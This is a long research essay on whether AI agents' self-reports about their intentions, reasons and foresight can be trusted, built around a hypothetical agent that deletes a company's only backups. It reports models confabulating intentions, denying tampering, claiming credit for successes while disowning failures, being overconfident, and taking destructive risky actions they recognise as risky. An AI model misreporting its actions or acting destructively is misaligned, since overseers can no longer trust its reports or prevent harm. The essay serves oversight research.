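This is good evidence that the reports are grounded and that the route is internal. It also counts against the simplest version of the threshold rule, in which a model reacts only to the size of a disturbance. With random vectors of the same size, the models did worse than chance at finding the right word. The concepts that models located well also differed from the others more in how well the changes they caused matched what the gate heads respond to than in the size of those changes.

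It is harder to say whether the gate heads perform second-order computation. Zou and colleagues count the detection of an internal change as introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. A critic could reply that the gate heads may be a more selective alarm, which responds to certain patterns without representing them as the model's own states. Singh and colleagues' test with manipulated prompts would help answer this if it tracked the gate heads.

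The gate heads suggest one way a model could hold information and fail to report it. Macar and co-authors (2026), as summarised by Zou and colleagues, had found a similar arrangement, in which some features carry evidence of an injection and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the default answer "no".

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw information disappear before it reached the answer. They calculated what their 64-layer Qwen model would have answered if it had stopped at each layer. Signs of the injection appeared at about layer 48. The probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

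Their results also partly support Singh and colleagues. The Qwen model did about as well when researchers falsely told it in the prompt that they had retrained it, so it apparently couldn't detect what they had done to it. No prompt reliably brings out the ability, either. The document on how introspection might work, which had helped Qwen so much, reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75% to 38%.

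Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no ability to observe internal states in eight downloadable models with up to 15 billion parameters. He altered the models' activations without planting a named concept and asked them whether their computation had changed. In the largest set of trials, which covered two of the models, using their reports to tell an altered run from an unaltered one would have worked 50.07% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

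The activations still contained information about whether Ferrara had intervened. Probes trained on them detected interventions with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in the other, and probes on later layers made no errors on a small test set. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer almost every time, but expressed less confidence in it after an intervention. After Ferrara trained a copy of this model to report interventions, the copy was right on all 200 test runs.

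These negative results are compatible with the positive ones because the experiments used different alterations and questions. Zou and colleagues inserted meaningful concepts that they already knew the models could locate, whereas Ferrara's alterations had no such meaning. The comparison suggests that any ability these models have to observe their internal states is narrow, and that success with one kind of state is weak evidence of success with another.

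Language models may report their own activations poorly because their ordinary training is on text, which contains almost no information about those activations. Geiping trained models on questions about their internal workings that researchers can check. For example, some models send each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks called experts, and one question was which expert a given layer had ranked highest for the word "cat". With 256 experts, a guess would almost always be wrong. Geiping reports that models can learn to answer several kinds of question like this without losing other abilities.

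A model trained on such questions would not necessarily give better reasons for its actions. Binder and colleagues' models became better at predicting their own short answers but showed no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge. Some states may also be easier to report than others. Zou and colleagues cite a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and co-authors on which of its representations a model can put into words.

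### From noticing a state to knowing a reason

An injected concept stands out because nothing in the conversation leads to it. The thought that the archive folder holds the only backups would follow naturally from the disk agent's file listing, so an agent that can detect only anomalies would not detect it. Lindsey says it is unclear how the injection results carry over to more natural conditions, and this difference is one reason they might not.

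Even an agent that could report everything it had represented might be wrong about which of those things led to the deletion. The cause depends on what the agent would have done if one of them had been different, and no single internal state necessarily contains this information.

Some experiments bear more directly on reports of reasons. Lindsey found signs that Claude uses its earlier activations when judging whether it meant to write a word. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) found that accurate reports of trained preferences share more of their internal causes with the model's decisions than inaccurate reports do.

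Self-prediction could help in principle, because the engineer can often turn a question about reasons into one about behaviour, such as "Would you still have deleted the folder if a second copy had existed?" But an agent's job involves many steps, and the models in Binder and colleagues' study couldn't predict even their own film reviews.

Binder and colleagues also found no advantage for self-prediction in their test closest to a question about reasons. They trained models to predict whether they would change an answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?", which requires knowing how much a particular influence affects them. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o, trained on the same behaviour, predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. The engineer would learn more by putting a second copy on another server and running the agent again than by asking the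 agent for its reasons.

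## Can a model tell what it meant to say from what it did not?

An agent confronted with the missing backups may well tell the engineer, "I didn't mean to do that." This could mean that it didn't intend the loss, or that it didn't intend to run the command at all. The second claim is easier to test because researchers can make it true. They do this by inserting text they wrote, called a *prefill*, into a model's answer as if the model had written it.

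All three versions of the disk agent meant to run the command, so the engineer can't use a prefill test to find out which one she has. But the test can show whether a model has any usable record of what it was about to say, beyond what anyone could work out from the transcript.

### A word that somebody else wrote

Lindsey gave Claude models a short sentence, such as "The basketball bounced off the rim", and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey then wrote the model's answer for it, using a random word such as "bread". When asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", the models usually said it was an accident.

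They were right, but a model could reach that answer in two ways. It could reread the sentence and notice that "bread" is an unlikely response, as any other reader could. Or it could compare "bread" with its activations from before the reply, which held a prediction of what it would say. Lindsey calls these predictions the model's prior "intentions" because they determine what it writes.

To separate the two, Lindsey injected the concept "bread" into the activations at the sentence, before the prefilled word. The visible text stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often and more often said it had meant to write it. Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each reply claimed the word as intended.

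Several controls support the result:

- Lindsey also injected vectors for unrelated words. The matching word reduced disavowals further than these did, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the network.
- Injecting "bread" after the prefill, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, had no similar effect. The altered state had to come before the word.
- Lindsey asked the model to copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it.

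The effect was largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, though many other Claude models showed some of it. In Opus 4.1 it peaked slightly over halfway through the network. Injecting about two-thirds of the way through, where the model had been best at noticing injected thoughts, didn't work. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

When Opus 4.1 accepted a word as its own, it also explained why the word had come to mind. In one case the explanation was plausible and the model gave it confidently. In the "bread" case, the explanation was so odd that the model backed away from it. Neither explanation could be right about where the word came from, because Lindsey had chosen the word at random.

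### Right about the plan, wrong about the cause

The false report may have been partly true. Lindsey took the "bread" vector from activations recorded just before a model talks about bread, so injecting it may produce something like a plan to say "bread". When Lindsey injected vectors at the same place and let the models answer freely, the models named a related word much more often than chance. A model that says "I was going to say bread" might therefore be describing its altered state fairly accurately.

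But "I said it because I meant to" is false, since the researcher would have inserted the word whatever the model's activations were. The model is a little like Louis, who wanted his uncle dead and then killed him by accident. It has a state that matches the result but did not produce it.

The agent could make the same mistake with the disk. Suppose it had been planning to delete the archive folder, but a faulty script deleted it first and the log attributes the command to the agent. When the engineer asks whether the agent meant to delete the folder, it may say yes because the deletion matches its plan.

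The experiment also does not establish how closely the altered state resembles a plan. Adding "bread" to the activations at the sentence could make the sentence seem to be about bread, and the model might then infer that "bread" was a natural reply. Lindsey accepts that there is a spectrum between recomputing an answer from the text and checking an intention the model had already formed. The experiment does show that the model's answer depends on an earlier internal state, which a reader of the transcript could not access.

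### "I didn't mean to" or "I shouldn't have"?

Lindsey's prefills were harmless words that made no sense in context. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, put the same question to ten downloadable models after prefilling the openings of answers to harmful requests. When the prefill changed whether a model refused, the models claimed an average of 25.3% of the resulting answers as intended. Qwen3-14B was the best at telling the prefilled answers from its own. It claimed 12.7% of the prefilled answers and about 87% of those it had written without a prefill.

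The researchers also asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" The three largest Qwen models nearly always said no, whether or not the response had been prefilled. Qwen3-14B therefore usually denied having meant the prefilled answer and also denied that anyone had interfered. The two denials are consistent, because people can say things by accident without interference, but the second was wrong.

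The reasons the models gave suggest that they were responding partly to safety concerns. The Llama models cited a policy or ethical guideline in about half of their disavowals, and the Gemma models cited a failure of their safety protocols in about half of theirs. When Nguyen and colleagues edited six models to remove a direction in their activations associated with refusing requests, the difference between prefilled and natural answers shrank to within six percentage points of zero. Removing random directions also narrowed the difference in some models, so the refusal direction is not the only factor.

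They then tried harmless prefills of the same length. The Qwen models claimed prefilled and natural answers at almost the same rate, while the two Gemma models still told them apart. For the Qwen models at least, "I didn't mean to say that" seems to depend on the content being harmful, so it is closer to "I shouldn't have said that." A well-trained model would probably also disown destroying a company's only backups, whatever it had been planning when it did so.

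### Surprisal and entropy

A word that a model didn't mean to say should usually be one that it thought unlikely. *Surprisal* measures how unlikely. If the model gave a piece of text the probability *p*, its surprisal is

S = −log *p*.

Surprisal calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A word with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6 nats.

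*Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is before the next piece of text arrives. It is the average surprisal the model should expect, given the probabilities *p* it assigns to all the possible next pieces:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*.

The entropy is 0.69 nats if two words are equally likely, but only 0.06 if one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. Both the probabilities and the entropy concern the next piece of text, not whether the agent expected the company to lose its data.

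Cetoli (2026) tested 19 downloadable models in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*. Each time a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. In all 19 models, surprisal and entropy were higher after the swaps than in untouched answers, but fewer than 0.1% of the replies mentioned that a word had been substituted.

Some replies instead treated the inserted word as the model's own mistake. In one, Qwen2.5-72B had written that there are seven days in a week when the program inserted "Rowboat". The model apologised and said it had meant to say "That's all!", confabulating an intention that nobody had asked about. The rise in surprisal doesn't show that the models recognised an intrusion, because most of the replies became incoherent or kept returning to the odd word, which makes text harder to predict.

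### Where the surprise signal is

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a signal inside the network, mostly in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an older model from Meta. They first had five chat models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 questions. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other models' answers. The base version of Llama, trained only to continue text, showed almost no difference. Further training as an assistant therefore seems to make a model respond differently to its own writing, even when it isn't asked who wrote it.

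To see how surprise might contribute, they took a fixed piece of text, added one word of known surprisal S, and measured how the model's entropy changed from H to H′. The results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ *a* × (S − H) / H + β

The term (S − H) / H measures how much more surprising the word was than the model's predictions implied. The slope *a* was similar for the base model, the chat model reading web pages and the chat model starting a reply. β was close to zero in the first two cases but strongly negative in the third. So at the start of a reply, the chat model's predictions became more certain even after a word exactly as surprising as expected.

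They then grouped the model's activations by the surprisal of the latest piece of text and averaged each group. Steering the model towards the high-surprisal averages raised the entropy of its next prediction, and steering it towards the low-surprisal averages lowered that entropy. So the model has an internal representation of how surprising its input is, which affects how confident its next prediction is.

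They found representations of the model's own entropy in the same way, but steering along these across their whole range shifted the model's entropy by only about 0.04 nats in a chat. A researcher may be able to read a quantity from a network's activations even though the network makes little use of it.

### Settling on a topic before the first word

Surprise at a single word is different from having planned to say something else, so Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for a plan. They wrote eight pairs of requests in which one leaves the topic open and the other fixes it, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting".

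The chat version of Llama kept returning to the same few topics when given the open request 50 times, while the base version's answers varied more. This held for all eight subjects, including sports, inventions and philosophers. Repetition alone doesn't show when the model chose, because it might pick the same food every time but not until it has to name one.

A second test bears more directly on when the model settles on a topic. The researchers started the answer with "Haggis is" and let the model continue. The chat model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher after the open request than after the request to describe haggis. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because naming a topic narrowed down what might come next. The researchers take the chat model's higher entropy as a sign that haggis conflicted with a topic it had already settled on. Other work had found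 that Claude chose a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it.

### Swapping the stored intention

If the model stores its plan, changing the plan afterwards should change the model's report about its answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response, known as a prefill. Llama had to answer the request, look for signs of a prefill, and then judge whether there was one.

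The researchers took the intermediate results that the model had stored while reading the open request and replaced them with those from the matching specific request, a technique called *patching*. The model's input text stayed the same.

| Request in the text | How the answer began | Verdict without patching | Stored results replaced with those for | Verdict after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
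| Think of a food | The model chose its own topic | Not prefilled | Describe haggis | Prefilled |
| Think of a food | The researchers wrote "Haggis is" | Prefilled | Describe haggis | Not prefilled |

The false report of a prefill appeared in all eight subjects, but only at some patching times. Patching from the first word of the answer produced it in five of them. Testing several patching times gave each subject more than one chance to produce the false report, so the result is somewhat weaker than eight out of eight suggests.

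The reverse test used the five subjects in which the model reliably noticed short prefills. Before patching, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Patching reduced this to below 0.01 for four subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth, chemical elements.

The patch worked even when the researchers applied it after the model had finished answering, just before it assessed its answer. A patch applied that late can't have changed the answer or the activations at the answer, so the model must do at least part of the comparison when it prepares its verdict, using what it stored when it read the request.

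The researchers describe the model's stored results as its intention, but the patch changes more than the intention. Results computed from "Describe haggis" presumably contain information about the request itself as well as any plan for answering it. To anyone who thought the question was about haggis, an essay on pizza would look out of place and an essay on haggis would look fine. So the model may be checking whether the answer fits the request, not whether it fits what the model had planned to say. A cleaner test would keep the request fixed and change only the plan. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" comes closer to doing this.

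The model's explanations of its verdicts are doubtful. In one example without patching, it correctly reported a prefill and explained that the first sentence seemed more poetic than its usual tone, but its instructions had suggested looking for changes of style. Patching also reversed verdicts without changing a word of the answer, so the answer's style can't explain those reversals.

### Two separate routes

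One natural hypothesis is that the model registers surprise at a foreign phrase and later reports that surprise as "I didn't write this." Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this by calculating, at each layer, how the patch changed the information that attention drew from the request. They then split that change into the part that lay in the directions they had found for surprise and entropy and the part that lay outside them.

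Adding only the surprise and entropy part left the verdict where it had been without the patch. Adding only the remainder produced the full effect. The information that changed the verdict therefore lay outside the identified surprise and entropy directions, and the model's stated verdict and its internal surprise signal follow different pathways.

This makes it harder to use a surprise signal to check a self-report. If a researcher found a strong surprise signal at the delete command in the disk agent's transcript, that would suggest the model had not predicted the command, but it wouldn't show that the agent's later "I didn't mean to run that" came from the signal. An agent could also have the signal and never mention it.

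### From short answers to long jobs

The researchers note that they ran some of the experiments only on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and that all their models were well behind the best available. They used simple prompts and didn't test agents at work. An agent's transcript alternates between its own writing and material such as file listings and tool results, and the researchers don't know how well a model recognizes its own text in that mixture.

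*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap with newer models. The researchers first asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they prefer independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text arguing for the option that the model normally rejects. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were placed, and it never denied writing text that was its own. With the most helpful prompting the researchers tried, it identified 95% of the insertions placed in its reasoning.

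Opus 4.5 also often reacted to text it hadn't written by going back to its usual preference, without reporting that the text had been inserted. At other times it reported the insertion but followed it anyway. Its behaviour and its report didn't match in 32% to 40% of trials.

The researchers then showed models transcripts of agents repairing software and asked whether the earlier messages were their own. Opus 4.5 did well on these transcripts but was close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Hidden formatting tags that the test software added to some messages also changed the answers. Some apparent self-recognition may therefore depend on incidental clues.

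The most troubling result for the engineer is that several models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a job as their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models confuse who wrote something with who deserves credit or blame for it. Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly every job, including most of its own successful ones.

By the time the engineer asks about the deletion, the transcript usually shows that the backups are gone. She could ask the agent the same question using a copy of the transcript that ends just after the command, before anyone discovers the damage. If the agent says it meant to run the command when given the shorter transcript, and denies it only when the transcript includes the loss, then its "I didn't mean to" is a response to the loss.

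## Does surprise at an outcome show that the agent did not foresee it?

An agent may also sound surprised when it learns what it has done. Suppose the engineer tells the disk agent that the backups are gone, and it replies, "That's not what I expected. I had no idea those were the only copies." One could argue that the agent didn't expect the loss, because it is surprised and nobody is surprised by what they expected.

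The argument works if "surprised" means that the agent had thought the loss unlikely. But the engineer has only read a sentence that expresses surprise, and an agent can write such a sentence about a loss it foresaw.

### How an agent can foresee a loss and still sound surprised

A model writes its reply to fit the text before it, which here includes news of a disaster. People who get such news usually sound shocked, and a model trained on their writing may too. As with stated reasons, the engineer can check whether a different model would write the same thing given the same transcript.

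People also express surprise at things they thought likely. A man whose dog has been ill for months may say he can't believe it has died. And surprise at an unlikely outcome doesn't show that nobody considered it. If the agent thought there was a 20% chance that the folder held the only backups, it could accurately say "I didn't expect that" after destroying them. But it knowingly took that risk, which is closer to recklessness than to ignorance.

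The agent may be surprised by something other than the loss of the backups. Suppose it knew that deleting the folder would leave the company without backups, and the database failed an hour later. The agent could honestly say it hadn't expected the company to lose its customer data, so the engineer would need to ask which part of the outcome it hadn't expected.

The agent may also fail to connect the outcome with its own forecast. Suppose it noted on Monday that the folder held the database backups, and on Tuesday a monitoring tool reports that a scheduled job can't find a file. If the harness has dropped Monday's reasoning and the error message doesn't mention backups, the agent may treat the failure as unexplained and start looking for a bug.

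### What the surprise is worth

The engineer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the surprise should change her mind. Let *F* mean that the agent foresaw the loss, *U* that it didn't, and *S* that it sounds surprised. Then

P(*F* | *S*) = P(*S* | *F*) P(*F*) / [P(*S* | *F*) P(*F*) + P(*S* | *U*) P(*U*)].

Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the agent foresaw the loss, and that agents sound surprised in 80% of cases where they didn't foresee a loss and in 40% of cases where they did. If this agent sounds surprised, the probability that it foresaw the loss is 0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 33%. If agents that foresaw a loss sounded surprised only 5% of the time, the probability would be about 6%.

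| How often an agent that foresaw the loss would sound surprised | Probability that it foresaw the loss if it sounds surprised | Probability that it foresaw the loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 33% | 75% |
| 5% | 6% | 83% |

These numbers are only illustrative. In the last column, a calm reply is evidence that the agent foresaw the loss, but this assumes that agents usually sound surprised by losses they didn't foresee. If they sounded surprised only half the time, a calm reply would leave the probability of foresight at about 55% in the middle row. A model that has learned to stay composed with upset users might well sound surprised that rarely.

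To judge whether an agent's surprise at a loss shows that it didn't foresee it, we need to know how often agents sound surprised by losses they did foresee, and nobody appears to have measured this well. Research on surprise in language models often measures surprisal, which is how improbable a piece of text is to the model. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, notes that calling a model "surprised" in this sense doesn't attribute a human reaction to it. Surprisal can't replace the missing measurement, because a model's internal surprise signal and its reports about itself can come from separate processes.

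To measure how often agents express surprise at a loss they foresaw, researchers would have to know which agents foresaw it without relying on what those agents said afterwards. They could start with runs in which the agent wrote down the loss before acting, remove that line from the transcript, tell the agent about the loss, and count how often it expresses surprise. But agents that foresee a loss without writing it down may react differently. The wording of the message would probably matter too, so the researchers should compare an angry message with a plain line in a log.

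### The "surprised" vector

A signal inside the model might seem more trustworthy than what it says. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced. They stress that finding them doesn't imply the model feels anything.

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, including "surprised", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each one, in which a character experiences that emotion. They recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories, skipping the opening of each story because the emotion might not be clear yet. To get the vector for surprise, they averaged the activations over the stories about surprise and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns prominent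 in emotionally neutral text. They could then measure how strongly the vector was active at any point in a conversation.

In one conversation, a user asked Claude to find the payment term in section 3 of "the contract I attached", but there was no attachment. The "surprised" vector was barely active on the user's message but rose sharply in Claude's reasoning, where it was strongest on phrases such as "I don't see" and "There's no file". Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the vector may respond broadly to situations that violate an assumption.

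If the same vector became active when the disk agent learned about the backups, that wouldn't prove to the engineer that the agent hadn't foreseen the loss. The vector comes from stories about characters, and it becomes active when the emotion it represents is relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write. The researchers found much the same representations whether the speaker was the user, the assistant or a generic person in a dialogue. Writing a surprised reply might therefore activate the vector even if the agent had predicted the loss.

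Another of their results makes it more plausible that a "surprised" vector active before the agent says anything reflects the reply it is about to write. In eight test conversations, the emotion vectors they measured just before Claude began its reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotions in the reply, compared with 0.59 for those measured at the end of the user's message.

The timing in the contract example fits either explanation. The file was already missing when Claude read the user's message, but the vector became active only when Claude put the problem into words. It may have taken Claude that long to notice, or the vector may have been responding to the words. The example also came from a search for transcripts in which a vector was especially active, so it doesn't show how often the vector is active when nothing has violated an assumption.

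The engineer can't use the vector to find out afterward whether the agent was surprised, because these vectors don't persistently track the assistant's own state. The researchers looked for a lasting signal by training a classifier on dialogues in which a speaker's emotion was sometimes hidden or irrelevant to the topic. It identified hidden emotions with 76% accuracy, compared with about 7% for random guessing among the 15 emotions. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, so the researchers doubted that it had found a lasting emotional state. They think the model may store any such state in a less direct form and retrieve it when needed.

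Researchers could make the vector more useful by running a controlled comparison. They could give two groups of agents the same file listing, tell just one group that the folder holds the only backups, and have both groups delete the folder. They could then insert the same report of the loss into every transcript and measure the vector while the agents read it, before they reply. If the vector is consistently weaker in the agents that knew, it carries some information about what they expected. If it is equally strong in both groups, it is probably responding to the bad news.

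### What people and models do after a surprise

Surprise might also show in what an agent does next, as it can in people even when they don't put it into words. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had people and language models choose between two options 100 times without telling them the odds. After each choice, they saw how many points both options had given. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points, while the risky option gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise.

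People who had just chosen the risky option switched away from it 33% of the time after the rare loss, compared with 22% after the usual gain. That could simply be a reaction to losing points. But people who had just chosen the safe option also switched more often after the rare loss (58% of the time, compared with 48% after the usual gain), even though this meant moving to the option that had just done badly.

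In another task, the risky option usually lost 1 point but occasionally won 10. People who had chosen it switched away 67% of the time after winning 10 and 48% of the time after losing 1. Psychologists call this pattern "surprise triggers change", because an unexpected result makes people more likely to switch, even when the result was good.

The models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, showed no such effect. They mostly chose the option with the highest payoff in the previous round. That rule matched between 78% and 91% of their choices on average, depending on the model and how it received its history, compared with 67% of people's choices.

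Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that the effect may be absent because language models have no expectations about outcomes and only respond to prompts. Their data don't establish this. A model that copies the last winning choice would behave this way whether or not it had expected a different result. The models tested were also small, inexpensive and now old. It is safer not to assume that a surprised agent will behave like a surprised person.

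The engineer would therefore have to find out how this model behaves when it has or hasn't foreseen a loss. She could run the disk job with several agents, telling only some of them about the backups, then report the loss and watch what they do. The uninformed agents might stop and search other servers for copies, while the informed ones carry on with the next task. If so, she could check which group the original agent resembled. If both groups react the same way, she can't use the original agent's reaction to judge whether it foresaw the loss.

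### Getting the forecast before the outcome

Most of these difficulties arise because the engineer is trying to infer the agent's forecast from its reaction. A forecast recorded before anyone knew the outcome would be better evidence.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts like this for 100 software repairs attempted by AI agents. Other agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, while it was under way or after seeing the finished repair. The forecasts were generally much too optimistic. After seeing the repairs, agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex gave them an average 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% were.

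An agent with such forecasts would have good reason to be surprised by a failed repair. But an agent's forecasts may be too uniform to reveal anything about a particular job. Before the work began, agents built on Gemini 3 Pro estimated an average 99% chance of success on tasks that Gemini completed 22% of the time. If the disk agent similarly predicts that every deletion will be harmless, its forecast would show that it didn't expect the loss, but not that it had considered what was in the archive folder.

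Asking the acting agent for a forecast can also change what it does. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) let agents consult a prediction of their next action's consequences, generated by default by the same model as the agent. On a set of digital office tasks, agents that consulted a prediction changed their action 88% to 95% of the time, although by the researchers' measure this rarely made the action safer. In a related test, some of the safety gains from predictions remained after the researchers corrupted the predictions, so a forecast may affect behaviour even when its content is wrong.

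Asking the disk agent to predict the outcome before it deletes the folder may therefore change the behavior the engineer is investigating. She can avoid this by asking in a separate run. *AgentTime* (2026) did this with a simpler question. It asked agents how long a task would take, then timed them on the same task in another run. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median working times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes, respectively.

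For the disk job, the engineer can go further and question copies of the agent at the moment of decision:

1. Save everything the agent has in its context just before it writes the delete command, including its reasoning, and let the original agent continue undisturbed.
2. Ask fifty copies an open question, such as "What will change if you delete this folder?"
3. Ask another fifty a direct question, such as "Will the company lose any data that it can't recover?"
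4. Repeat both with a file listing that shows a second set of backups on another server.

Using separate copies for each question keeps the direct question from influencing the answers to the open one. The last step checks whether the copies use the evidence they are given. If they warn about lost backups just as often when a second set of backups exists, the warning is probably a habit.

The engineer can still do this after the loss if she has kept the transcript, but she should remove the loss from it rather than tell the agent to ignore it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar instruction on nine models. They asked the models to forecast events using only what people could have known before January 2023, though the models had probably learned some of the outcomes in training. The models forecast these events much better than events whose outcomes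 they couldn't have known, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned the forbidden knowledge.

The engineer's problem is easier because the agent learned about the loss from the transcript, not in training. She can remove that information by cutting the transcript off before the loss.

Asking the agent to recall its forecast is no substitute for a forecast recorded beforehand. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely they would have thought it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested newer models for this bias, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models estimated the likelihood of various outcomes of everyday situations. In separate conversations, Jhang told them an outcome and asked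 what they would have predicted from the situation alone.

In all four model configurations that Jhang formally tested for hindsight bias, the reconstructed estimates were slightly lower on average than the real forecasts. When Jhang left out the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet's reconstructed estimates rose by about 4 percentage points. Jhang doesn't explain the lower estimates, and the questions weren't about the models' own actions. But if agents also give lower estimates when reconstructing the risks of their own work, "I thought the risk was small" may slightly understate the risk they would have reported beforehand.

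### Being able to foresee is not the same as foreseeing

Suppose 45 of the 50 copies say that deleting the folder will destroy the company's only backups. This shows that the agent had read enough to foresee the loss, but not that it did foresee it, because nobody had asked the original agent the question.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, show how much a model's actions can differ from what it knows about risk. They built three tests from the same 328 risky situations. In one situation, a user with a nearly full disk asks an agent to free up space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. First, the researchers described each situation in general terms and asked models whether the action was risky. Next, they asked the same question but showed the models the detailed record of what the agent had done. Finally,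 they put the models in the agent's place just before the risky action and let them continue.

Every model recognised more than 98% of the risks from the general descriptions, but only 60% to 88% from the detailed records. When the models had to act, another model judged only 5% to 26% of their continuations completely safe. The gap was no smaller in the more capable models, though all the models tested are now old.

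These results don't show how often the acting models failed to foresee the harm, since some may have foreseen it and acted anyway. All the situations were risky, so a tendency to answer "yes" would also have raised the scores on the first two tests. But the study does show that a model's answer to a question about risk is poor evidence of what it takes into account when it acts.

One reason is that asking an agent what it foresaw can lead it to make a forecast it hadn't made before. Someone who has lived in a house for years may never have counted its windows. If asked how many there are, she can work out the right number by picturing each room, but she didn't have that number in mind before. Similarly, the disk agent may have read that the folder held backups and that the other servers had no copies without combining the two facts. A question about lost data can prompt it to combine them.

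The answer can also depend on how the question is asked. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, a reviewing agent gave a repair an 85% chance of being correct. Another reviewer, told to look for faults first, found that the repair was incomplete and gave it a 25% chance. The agent that wrote the repair may not have held either view, since it could have finished the work without estimating the chance that it was correct.

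Asking copies of the agent only what will change gives better evidence than asking them directly about lost data, because the open question doesn't mention the loss. If most copies bring up the backups, the loss was probably easy to infer from the file listing. Even so, the question prompts the copies to think about consequences, and the original agent may have been thinking only about disk space.

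If almost none of the copies can identify the loss even when asked directly, the original agent very probably didn't foresee it, provided the copies had the same information and no reason to hide what they knew. If the copies can identify the loss, the original agent may or may not have foreseen it. In that case, the company might prevent the next loss by having another copy of the model check each deletion. Tang and colleagues tried a check of this kind, in which the same model criticised an agent's proposed action before the agent carried it out. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of completely safe continuations rose from 18% to 80%.

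To learn what the agent foresaw, the engineer needs evidence that doesn't depend on asking it, such as a line about the backups in its original reasoning. She can also start a copy of the agent from the transcript just after the deletion, before anyone has reported a problem, and ask it to restore yesterday's customer table. If it goes straight to the archive folder to look for a backup, it probably hadn't registered what it deleted. If it replies that it has just deleted the only backups, it may have known all along, or it may have realized this only because the new task made it think about backups.

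## Do stated reasons match the factors that change the agent's choice?

Suppose the disk agent says it deleted the archive folder to free up space, and picked that folder because it was the largest. The engineer can check both claims without asking the agent anything more. If the agent deleted the folder to free up space, it should leave the folder alone when it can get the space another way. If it picked the archive for its size, it should pick another folder when the archive is small.

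A *counterfactual test* changes one feature of a situation and reruns the agent to see whether its behaviour changes. The formal definitions of intention rely on the same comparison. The engineer has to run each version many times and compare how often the agent deletes the folder, because its choice can vary between runs of the same version.

### Testing the disk agent's reason

The engineer would first restore the disk and run the original job a hundred times. Suppose the agent deletes the archive in 60 of those runs. She would then test two changes separately. In one, she adds to the task description that the disk also holds 500 GB of temporary files the agent may delete. In the other, she tells the agent that another server holds a second set of the backups.

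| What happened originally | If the agent can free space elsewhere | If a second backup exists |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted the backups gone | It still deletes the archive | It goes after the second copy too, or has less reason to delete the first |
| It knew about the backups and tolerated losing them | It mostly clears the temporary files | It deletes the archive as often as before, or more often |
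| It didn't know about the backups | It mostly clears the temporary files | It deletes the archive as often as before, unless the news makes it look more closely |

The agent's stated reason, "to free up space", describes what drove its behaviour fairly well if deletions fall from 60 to 5 when the temporary files are available, but not if they stay near 60.

The temporary files can't show whether the agent knew about the backups, because it should switch to them whether or not it knew. Telling the agent about the second backup might show this. If deletions then rise from 60 to 85, the prospect of losing the only copy had probably deterred the agent in some runs, so the agent must have been aware of it. But the agent could also take the news as a hint that the engineer doesn't mind losing the folder.

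Small differences in rates between versions are weak evidence of a real effect. With a hundred runs of each version and rates around 60%, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 10 percentage points.

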